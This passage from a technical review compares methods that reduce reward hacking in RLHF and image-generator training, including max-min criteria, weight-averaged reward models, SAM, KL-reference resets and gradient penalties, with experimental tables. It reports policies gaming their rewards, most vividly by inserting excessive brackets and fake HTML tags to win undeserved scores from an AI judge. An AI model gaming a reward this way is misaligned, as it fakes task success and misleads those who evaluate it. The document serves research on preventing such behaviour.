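|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | −0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 1.71 |
| 3 | −1 | 0% | 0% | −0.70 |
| 4 | −1 | 0% | 0% | −0.70 |

Both policies have an average proxy reward of 1, so the proxy can't separate them. For X, χ² is 1, so the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy can't lower its score, and the worst case is 0.70. For Y, χ² is 3 and the worst case is −0.31, which is below the reference policy's average of 0. The reward in the last column has a correlation of exactly 0.7 with the proxy, but under it type 1 answers are bad. The max-min criterion therefore selects X. This doesn't establish that type 1 is bad, and if type 1 were really the best answer, choosing X would lose some true reward.

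Taking the minimum over an ensemble is similar but more pessimistic, because it can use a different model's score for each answer. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 4 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 4. The minimum score is 0 for both answers, so the policy's average is 0. A max-min method restricted to these two models would give the policy 2, which is its average under each model.

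Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method mainly with ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². ORPO penalises any departure from the reference policy, even one that the proxy fully explains, such as X's. They tested the methods on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and a small gardening game, and on an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They ran each method with five random seeds.

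In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and RLHF tasks, max-min training gave the best worst-case reward, but its true reward was only competitive with ORPO's. The worst-case result is less informative because max-min training maximises that quantity directly and ORPO does not. The RLHF task also included an ensemble of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues studied. Its true reward was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case reward was lower than max-min training's.

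Part of the improvement over ORPO came from better estimation. Both methods train a separate network to estimate how much more often the policy takes each action than the reference policy does. The original ORPO trained that network too little. When Liu, Sun and Zheng trained it for longer, ORPO's worst-case reward improved too, and in some tasks it took fewer actions that the reference policy never takes. Such actions are a weak point of the approach, because the correlation places no limit on how bad they could be. The researchers left trajectories with such actions out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

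They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the least favourable reward easier to interpret. In the traffic simulation, that reward put most of its weight on acceleration, which suggests that policies trained on the proxy exploit acceleration most. This version did best when the assumed features were the right ones, but its performance declined when the researchers judged it by features it had not seen in training.

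The value of r is a further assumption. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But a higher r means a more trustworthy proxy by definition, so it raises the worst-case return of any policy with a positive average proxy reward, even if the policy stays the same. To reduce this problem, they also tested the finished traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. Max-min training had a higher average and less variation than ORPO over a wide range of correlations. Developers could also estimate r directly by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's outputs, although those ratings would not cover outputs that only a heavily optimised policy produces.

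## Fitting experiments: averaged and flat reward models

Larger ensembles take more compute to run, but averaging the members' weights produces a single network that takes no more compute than one member. Developers can also train a single reward model in a way that steers it towards a flat region of the loss landscape.

### Why averaging weights can work

The average of two good networks is often a bad one. In the earlier model with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of zero, but their average is (0, 0), which has a loss of 1. The weights (1.25, 0.8) also have a loss of zero. Their average with (1, 1) is (1.125, 0.9), which has a loss of 0.00016.

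To find out which case they are in, researchers follow the straight line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_A + α · θ_B, with α running from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. It is 1 for the first pair above and 0.00016 for the second. Two solutions have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is zero or nearly zero.

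Networks trained from scratch usually aren't linearly connected. One reason is that hidden units have no fixed order. If unit 1 detects politeness and unit 2 detects length in one network, and the roles are reversed in the other, averaging the two produces units that each detect a mixture. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained network too little to rearrange its units. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments on image classifiers in which copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model were linearly connected, but copies trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they began with the same random weights.

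If the models' weights are close together, a model with their average weights gives nearly the average of their scores. To a first approximation, each model's score differs from the averaged model's score by the gradient times the difference in weights, and these differences add up to zero across the models.

### Weight Averaged Reward Models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to average the weights of reward models. Its experiments used small versions of PaLM, which Google has since replaced, so its performance results are now mainly of historical interest. But later work still uses WARM as a baseline.

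The team trained ten reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. A larger PaLM model supplied the preference labels. All ten shared one pretrained model and one final layer, which the researchers had trained with the rest of the network frozen. This step, called linear probing, keeps fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained features and so helps the models stay connected. The researchers then varied three things:

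- the order of the training examples
- the learning rate (one of three values) and the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training (5% or 10%)
- the starting point, which was one of three checkpoints from an earlier stage of fine-tuning on good summaries

Averaging models would be pointless if they were too similar, but there could be a barrier between them if they differed too much. The tested pairs of models had no barrier. Each model was right on about 76% of new pairs of summaries, and averaging two models improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

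Ramé and colleagues ranked the ten models by accuracy on 92,000 new pairs and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the averaged model's score. To detect reward hacking, they also scored the policy with a larger, separately pretrained reward model. This control reward rose and then collapsed when the policy was trained on a single reward model. With averaged models it rose higher and collapsed later, and averaging six worked better than averaging two. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, which they suspect is because the last four models were less accurate.

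They also had the PaLM model that labelled the training data compare summaries from different policies. The policy trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six models beat one trained for 3,000 steps on a single model 79.4% of the time. That single model was the best of ten, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference. But the labeller defined the true reward in this experiment, so a bias in its preferences would count as quality in both training and testing.

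### Weights or scores

If averaging weights gives nearly the same scores as an ensemble, it should give nearly the same results. It did on the new summary pairs, but under reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the average of two models had a clearly higher control reward than the one trained with an ensemble of the same two. If averaging made the scores smaller, the KL penalty would be relatively stronger and the policy would move more slowly, which could explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the averaged model was also ahead when the researchers compared policies at equal KL distances. They didn't test larger ensembles because that would have taken too much compute.

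Ramé and colleagues offer another explanation, based on memorised errors. They reversed 25% of the training labels at random, trained pairs of reward models on the altered data, and compared averaging each pair's weights with averaging its scores. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the reversed labels. It was slightly worse on correctly labelled training examples, but as good or better on held-out data. Its advantage was largest on summaries from other policies, where it was at most about two percentage points.

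A simplified two-layer model shows how this could happen. The first layer extracts features from the text, and the second decides how much each one counts. Suppose only one of two reward models has learned a certain feature. In an ensemble, the feature has half its usual influence. After weight averaging, the first layer extracts it at half strength and the second layer gives it half the weight, so its influence falls to a quarter. For a large number of models, a feature that each run learns with probability p has an influence of

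- p in an ensemble
- p² after weight averaging

In a network with more layers, the exponent would be the number of layers. The features and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Feature | Runs that learn it | Influence in an ensemble | Influence after weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for long summaries | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage of the main point | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
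| Memorised quirk of a few mislabelled pairs | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Subtle sign of a factual error | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Averaging almost removes the memorised quirk, but it also removes the subtle sign of an error, because it keeps or removes a feature based only on how often the runs learn it. The preference for length keeps its full influence and becomes stronger relative to everything else. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too. Their test, like Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments, reversed labels at random. Such errors favour no particular kind of answer, so averaging removes them best.

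The comparisons distinguish fairly well between two causes of improvement, reduced variance and reduced memorisation. An ensemble of two models has lower variance than a single model because their accidental errors partly cancel. With noisy labels, averaging weights improves on the ensemble, which fits the explanation that it reduces memorisation. Flatness is a third possible cause. Earlier researchers found that weight averaging leads to flatter solutions. Ramé and colleagues suggest that it also makes the reward change more smoothly between similar texts, but they measured neither this smoothness nor the sharpness of their reward models.

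Unlike an ensemble, weight averaging requires members with shared pretraining. This is a drawback because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining and so shared fewer errors. An averaged model also gives only one score, so developers can't use disagreement among its members as a warning.

### Later tests of averaging

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested weight averaging when the reward model is retrained repeatedly. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label outputs from the latest policy, then trained a new proxy on the labels. Next, they trained the policy on the newest proxy, on an ensemble of all the proxies so far, or on a single model with the proxies' averaged weights. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds. Weight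 averaging did not differ significantly from the ensembles except at intermediate KL distances, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

This is independent evidence, but not a replication of WARM. The proxies came from different rounds of data, and each began with a new random final layer instead of a shared, linearly probed one. They also had only 70 or 160 million parameters. Still, the result suggests that WARM's advantage over ensembles may depend on how developers train the models they average.

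*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) creates the variety inside one network. It uses a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several alternative subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Fu and Xue copy these layers of a fine-tuned model eight times, train the copies on preference data, and average them back into one ordinary reward model. One copy processes every token and receives 75% of the weight in the average. They use 1,000 preference pairs to learn how to divide the remaining 25%.

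On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best versions generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or a WARM average of three. The merged model took about twice as long to train as an ordinary one but ran at the same speed, while the ensemble was four times slower. The gold score still fell after its peak, so the policy was exploiting the proxy to some extent.

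One of their comparisons changes only whether the model is merged. When each token went to four experts besides the shared one, merging raised the gold score earlier and kept it fairly stable. With six, the merged model reached a higher peak and then declined, while the gold score with the unmerged model generally kept rising. Merging therefore doesn't reliably protect against exploitation, even when it improves the peak gold score. The gold score is also weak evidence because Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their biases. In a separate accuracy test, their ordinary TinyLlama reward model chose the more helpful answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing and makes it an easy baseline to beat.

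### Basins with different habits

Shared pretraining doesn't always lead to a single basin. Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between the 100 BERT models that Andriushchenko and colleagues drew on to test sharpness.

The models formed two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them. The twelve models in the smaller group made little use of word order, so they tended to classify "the lawyer paid the doctor" as following from "the doctor paid the lawyer". The larger group relied more on sentence structure. A model's group predicted its errors on such sentences much better than its sharpness did.

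The researchers also fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions and ungrammatical sentences. The table gives each basin's average score on ordinary test data and on harder or less familiar examples. Each task uses a different scale.

| Task | Larger basin, ordinary | Smaller basin, ordinary | Larger basin, harder | Smaller basin, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
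| Are two questions duplicates? (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

In the first task, scores differed by half a percentage point on ordinary data but by 20 points on the tricky sentences. In the third, the smaller "basin" was one model out of 48, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences, so developers can't simply choose the basin that most training runs reach. The larger basin wasn't better at everything in the first task either. Its models more often assumed that a sentence implies any clause it contains, an error that models in the smaller basin tended to avoid.

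Training longer rarely moved a model into the other basin. In the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in. This suggests that developers could identify a run's basin early and stop it if they knew that basin was the wrong one.

Averaging models from both basins may produce a model on the barrier between them. Six models picked at random from the 100 would have only a 45% chance of all coming from the larger group. Averaging within one basin avoids the barrier, but the averaged model can still behave like the others in that basin. Along the line between pairs of models that ignored word order, loss on the tricky sentences fell, but accuracy did not consistently rise. Low loss along a path doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the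 two groups on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but models partway along them did badly on the tricky sentences.

For reward models, this suggests choosing a basin before looking for a flat point or an average within it. Barriers can reveal several basins, but finding the better one requires a separate test of behaviour. Separate basins may be less common in newer models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without clear groups. Linear probing before fine-tuning, the step Ramé and colleagues used, also greatly reduced the barriers in BERT. Nobody has shown that reward models fall into basins that differ in how easily a policy can exploit them.

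### Flat fits to preference data

The best evidence on flatness in preference fitting comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · ln(policy probability / reference probability) as the reward of a response, up to a constant shared by all responses to a prompt. It adjusts the policy until these implicit rewards fit the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

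The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The lost probability tends to go to the response the model already favours most. Luo, Deng and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model with fixed features in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They find that lowering the probability of rejected responses causes the fastest changes in the directions of highest curvature, and that SAM can slow those changes.

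Luo and colleagues avoid SAM's second full gradient calculation by perturbing only the output layer, which contains 1.8% of the weights in one of their models and 4.6% in another. This adds only 2% to 3% to the training time. The table compares ordinary DPO with their version. The first four rows come from Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and the last from a Gemma model (2 billion).

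| Test | DPO | DPO with output-layer SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: wins against the annotators' preferred reply | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Summaries: wins against the annotators' preferred summary | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2: wins, adjusted for length | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Arena-Hard: wins | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Harmful requests refused | 70.8% | 75.4% |

The Gemma model refused 72.3% of the harmful requests before training. Ordinary DPO slightly lowered that rate, and the new version raised it. SAM also improved two variants of DPO. But SAM adds a setting, the perturbation size ρ. The researchers tried three values, and the Pythia results are for the best one. With ρ = 0.01, the dialogue win rate against the model before DPO was 65.5%, lower than the 70.5% for ordinary DPO.

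The Mistral model trained with SAM was slightly flatter, with a Hessian trace 11% lower (11,860 instead of 13,370). Its loss on held-out preference pairs was also lower, though its training loss was similar, so SAM improved generalisation. These results don't show that flatness was the cause, because SAM also reduced the unwanted shifts in probability that it was meant to prevent. Comparing finished models with equal loss and different sharpness would separate the two explanations.

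DPO also makes exploitation harder to study, because one set of weights defines both the reward and the policy. Perturbing the weights changes both, so the fitting and policy landscapes don't vary independently. Luo and colleagues showed that SAM can produce better policies from the same preferences. They didn't optimise a second policy against the implicit reward or track a gold score during training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward is harder to exploit.

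There is very little published work on flatness in explicit reward models for language. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, found that SAM improved results on language tasks most when training data were scarce. Preference data are often scarce, so SAM might help reward models too, but the tasks in that paper had correct answers and no policy that could exploit the model's errors.

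Stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints from a single training run, is a way to look for flat solutions with less compute. Ramé and colleagues tried it on their reward models but abandoned it because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar for averaging to help. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) reports a gain of about 1% on tests of toxicity and truthfulness from merging checkpoints of a model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO. That figure is for whichever of several merged models scored best on the same tests, so the optimiser's curse probably inflates it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) applies merging to repeated rounds of DPO. In both papers, the merged model is a policy, not a separate reward model.

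The closest study of an explicit reward model concerns image generation. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* measures a reward's sharpness, meaning how far it falls after a small, unfavourable change to the image. The researchers tracked sharpness and the scores from two other reward models while training an image generator on one reward model. Sharpness correlated negatively with both scores (−0.80 and −0.67). But all the measurements came from one kind of training run, and sharpness and exploitation could both have grown just because training continued. The method also leaves the reward model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't test whether a flatter fit is safer.

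## Reinforcement-learning experiments that penalise sharp maxima

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy in a way that avoids sharp maxima of the proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested two ways to do this on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. One resets the reference model of the KL penalty during training. The other, gradient regularisation, directly penalises the size of the policy's gradient.

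### Resetting the KL reference

The usual KL penalty uses the same reference model throughout training. With reference resets, the current policy becomes the new reference at regular intervals, so the penalty limits only how far the policy moves between resets. The idea comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, where the resets were meant to keep the KL term from outweighing the reward late in training.

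Ackermann and colleagues also had another reason to reset the reference, which is that gradient descent tends to drift towards flatter regions after the reward stops rising, even without an explicit penalty. A reset after this drift lets the next phase of training start from a flat region. They reset the reference every 200 steps to leave time for the gradient to shrink once the reward had levelled off.

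The experiment on resets used summaries of Reddit posts and followed Gao and colleagues' design. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and the proxy reward models were trained on those labels. The policies were then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table gives the share of summaries that scored higher than the data set's reference summary under the gold model.

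| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed KL reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

The smaller Pythia model trained with resets beat the larger one trained without them. Resets didn't improve Qwen 1.5B, which already had the highest win rate. For Pythia 1B, resets beat all six fixed penalty weights the researchers tried, so a badly tuned penalty doesn't explain the result. Resets had no consistent effect on DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp maxima to exploit.

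Resets might help simply by weakening the KL penalty. If one phase of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each output's probability by e^(R/β), apart from a constant factor. The next phase starts from the resulting policy and multiplies by the same amount again, so after k phases the policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(kR/β)

This is also the optimal policy for a single phase with penalty weight β/k. If only the optimum mattered, five phases at β = 0.3 would give the same policy as one long phase at β = 0.06.

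The researchers compared these two settings on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the policy trained with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Two policies with nearly the same proxy reward can therefore differ in quality, and the training method affects which one a developer gets. Lowering the penalty weight in stages while keeping the original reference worked better than a fixed weight, but not as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues explain that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just reached, whereas a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't. Staying near that region could help even if it isn't especially flat.

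To look for a link with flatness, they tracked one Pythia 1B training run with resets. They estimated sharpness by perturbing the policy's weights in 32 random directions and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. They also used the gold model to label pairs of the policy's current summaries, then calculated the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the loss fell together.

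This is weak evidence that flatness makes the reward model more accurate, since all three quantities could fall simply because the policy was changing less. The sharpness estimate is also rough, because 32 random directions are unlikely to include the steepest one in a network with a billion weights. A fall in the loss may also mean that the comparisons became easier, as the loss is lower when the two summaries in a pair differ clearly in quality.

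### Gradient regularisation with a learned reward

Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with an explicit penalty on the gradient. They trained Qwen policies on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the finished policies against reference answers. The researchers used the win rate during training to decide when to stop each run.

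| Regularisation | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size. It beat the ordinary KL penalty by 1.6 percentage points on each of the smaller models and by 6.4 on the largest. The researchers tried five KL weights on each smaller model but only two on the largest, so a better KL weight might have narrowed the 6.4-point gap. But they also tried only one strength of the gradient penalty on the largest model, and a better strength might have widened the gap.

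They also ran the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and the tuning of each penalty. The table above gives the middle results of those three runs for that model.

| Regularisation | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
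| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

In the third run, which had the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that reward hacking is less common with a strong reward model, which leaves less for the gradient penalty to prevent. Results varied much more between runs than between methods. The gradient penalty's best run scored 11.9 points higher than its worst, but its average was only about 2 points higher than that of either alternative. A developer who could identify the best of the three starting points would have gained more by using it than by changing the penalty.

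The gradient penalty adds little computation. In the mathematics experiments, generating the responses for one training step took 7.4 seconds. Updating the policy took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 seconds with it, so each step took about 1% longer. On AlpacaFarm, the runs with the gradient penalty reached their stopping points after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, compared with 30, 41 and 20 minutes for the runs with the KL penalty.

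Early stopping makes these results less informative about exploitation. Each win rate describes the policy before any later collapse, and the developer needs a trusted judge to know when to stop. As in the WARM experiments, the judge had also supplied the preferences, so the win rates can't reveal its biases.

In another experiment, the researchers varied only the strength of the gradient penalty, using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the gold reward model for summaries. The stronger the penalty, the lower the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own outputs. Strong penalties reduced the loss below its starting value, which they didn't see with an ordinary KL penalty or with resets. This is better causal evidence than the single run with resets because the researchers changed the penalty deliberately, although easier comparisons could still explain some of the fall.

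### Rules and an AI judge for mathematics

GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, allows a more direct test because researchers can check every final answer against the correct one without a gold reward model. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on it with two methods of judging correctness. The first used a program to check the answer. The second used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format. The table shows the share of test problems that the policies answered correctly.

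| Regularisation | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | AI judge, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, training against the AI judge almost destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. Policies added excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high scores. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty gave the higher accuracy.

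This is their strongest evidence that the gradient penalty can reduce reward hacking. The true reward is exact, and the smaller policy's results are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points under the AI judge. The larger policy's results, including the drop to 1.9%, were not repeated across seeds. The comparison with the KL penalty is less reliable, because the researchers reused the KL penalty's weight from their earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics. They didn't tune the gradient penalty's strength either, but they tried two learning rates with it and found that the higher one helped. They report no such trial for the KL penalty.

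The experiments also included judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters. With the gradient penalty, a policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did as well as an unregularised policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter one. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so using a smaller judge can save enough time to offset the extra gradient calculation.

In the unregularised runs, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. Developers might therefore use a growing gradient as a warning sign, but Ackermann and colleagues caution that the gradient would be misleading if the proxy had a flat but incorrect maximum. They advise developers to consider this possibility when using the method in a new setting, and to monitor separately for other kinds of reward hacking.

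When a program checked the answers, policies trained with the gradient penalty solved more problems than unregularised policies but scored slightly lower on format. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% accuracy with the penalty and 54.8% without regularisation. The difference appeared mainly after the first 250 steps, when accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularised policy's concentration on easy problems as a form of reward hacking. But most of the reward came from correct answers, so this could also be ordinary overtraining, and it is much weaker evidence of reward hacking than the collapse under the AI judge.

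### What the implemented penalty measures

The penalty in these experiments differs from the one in the theory. The second gradient calculation uses slightly shifted weights, which change how often the policy gives each response. An exact calculation would need new responses from the shifted policy, which would almost double the running time. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old responses without correcting for the difference. They also shift only the weights in the transformer blocks, not those in the first and last layers.

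They tested both choices by training Pythia 1B to write summaries, with one run per setting at each of four penalty strengths. Reusing the responses worked best, reaching 58.4%, compared with at most 54.6% when they reweighted the responses to match the shifted policy, 53.0% when they generated new ones, and 53.6% when they shifted every layer. They attribute the poor results with new responses to extra randomness in the gradient estimates. If these percentages are win rates on the same scale as in the experiments with resets, the best run still did worse than the tuned KL penalty, which reached 62.2%. The runs may have differed in length, but the comparison raises doubt about whether the gradient penalty is better for every task.

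Reusing responses also omits part of the curvature that the penalty is supposed to measure. Let A be a response's reward minus the group's average reward, and let s be the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the weights. The Hessian of the average proxy reward is the average over responses of

A · s sᵀ + A · ∇² ln(probability of the response)

The first term comes from changes in how often the policy gives each response, and the second from changes in s. Reusing the responses without reweighting them leaves only the second term.

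*Flat-RLVR*, which applies SAM to automatically checked answers, divides SAM's correction into the same two terms. It argues that the second roughly cancels across a group because the values of A add up to zero, assuming the network behaves almost linearly as its weights change. If that approximation also holds for the models in these experiments, the code left out most of the intended penalty by omitting the first term, and the benefit must have come largely from something else. The two versions that keep both terms also had worse best results than the one that omits the first. Each setting was run only once, so this doesn't establish that the theory is wrong, but the experiments are better evidence that the method works as implemented than that flatness is the reason.

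### Flattening the reward for image generators

Image generators allow a more literal version of the idea. A reward model can score a slightly altered image, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the alteration that lowers the score fastest. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* uses this to train diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps. Its flattened reward for an image x is

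r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

where r is the reward model's score and ρ the size of the alteration. The method also shifts the generator's weights, so each training step has four parts:

1. Generate an image and calculate the alteration, of length ρ, that lowers its score fastest.
2. Calculate the small change to the generator's weights that lowers the score fastest.
3. Generate the image again with the changed weights and add the alteration from part 1.
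4. Calculate how to raise the score of this worsened image, and apply that update to the original weights.

Training on the flattened reward is a better test than the paper's correlations between sharpness and other preference scores, because it changes the sharpness the policy encounters.

The researchers added their method to four existing ways of training an image generator on a reward model. In each case the reward model was HPSv2, which models human preferences between images. Two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward, were not used in training. The table gives the scores for one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the DrawBench prompts. The paper's ImageReward scores for its other set of prompts are inconsistent, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

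| Training method | HPSv2.1, standard | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore, standard | PickScore, flattened | ImageReward, standard | ImageReward, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 26.67 | 20.96 | 21.12 | −0.062 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 29.59 | 20.98 | 21.51 | −0.033 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 31.67 | 21.57 | 21.70 | 0.536 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 31.16 | 21.34 | 21.52 | 0.477 | 0.540 |

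Before training, the generator scored 24.02 on HPSv2.1, 21.02 on PickScore and −0.147 on ImageReward. Standard training with DRaFT-LV or AlignProp raised the training reward but slightly lowered PickScore, which may be a mild case of reward hacking. All three scores rose with the flattened reward.

However, the flattened reward also led to higher HPSv2.1 scores, so the generators differ in how well they optimised the proxy as well as in how they did it. Two rows of the table allow a rough comparison at nearly equal proxy scores. ReFL with the standard reward scored 31.08 on HPSv2.1, 21.57 on PickScore and 0.536 on ImageReward. DRTune with the flattened reward scored 31.16, 21.52 and 0.540, so it was no better overall. The two training methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out a benefit, but the paper has no comparison that holds the proxy score fixed.

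Changing only the image or only the weights usually helped too, but with DRTune, either change alone lowered PickScore on the second set of prompts from 21.91 to 21.83. The improvements were smaller on Flux.1-dev, the newest generator tested, where the flattened reward raised ReFL's PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64 and its ImageReward from 0.913 to 0.932.

Flattening the reward kept the generator closer to its starting point with ReFL but not with DRTune, so the method doesn't work just by limiting how far the generator moves. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL and rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

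PickScore and ImageReward are also learned models and may share some of HPSv2's errors, so the researchers asked 17 people to compare images made with and without their method. They present the answers as supporting evidence and acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions.

### Methods that measure only accuracy

Other researchers use ideas about sharpness to improve reasoning and don't measure reward hacking at all. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, give each token in a response its own weight during GRPO. Their starting point is that a token's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to

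w · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the policy gave the token and w is its weight. Improbable tokens produce the largest gradients, so the method gives them smaller weights. It calculates w from the token's logit h, the raw score that the network turns into a probability:

w = 2 · (σ(h/9) − 0.25), limited to the range from 0.9 to 1.4

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.1 and the lowest weight, and another has a probability of 0.9 and the highest weight. The weights reduce the first token's contribution from 0.90 to 0.81 and raise the second's from 0.10 to 0.14. The largest gradients therefore shrink by at most 10%, so the smoothing is mild.

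The weights have a second effect through clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The published formula applies an upper limit of 1.24 to the probability ratio multiplied by w. A token with a weight of 1.4 in an above-average response exceeds this limit before its probability has changed, so it contributes nothing to the update. The method would then stop reinforcing the tokens the policy is most confident about, which could affect training independently of any change in sharpness.

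Le and colleagues report that average accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.75 to 0.91 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On five sets of mathematics problems, the average rose from 40.6% to 43.0% with one training set and from 41.2% to 42.3% with another. The gradient had fewer spikes during training, and each run took 5% to 6% longer. But the results depend on the divisor in the formula for w. With 2 in place of 9, accuracy on the puzzles was 0.40, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The researchers compared different divisors on the same puzzle benchmark they used for the main result.

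These results provide no evidence about exploitation, because the policies were trained and tested with the same kind of check against correct answers. There was no separate true reward that could fall as the proxy rose. *Flat-RLVR* has the same limitation. Its main measure is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem is correct, which indicates how varied a policy's solutions are. Varied solutions may be useful, but a policy could also produce varied answers that all exploit a reward model.

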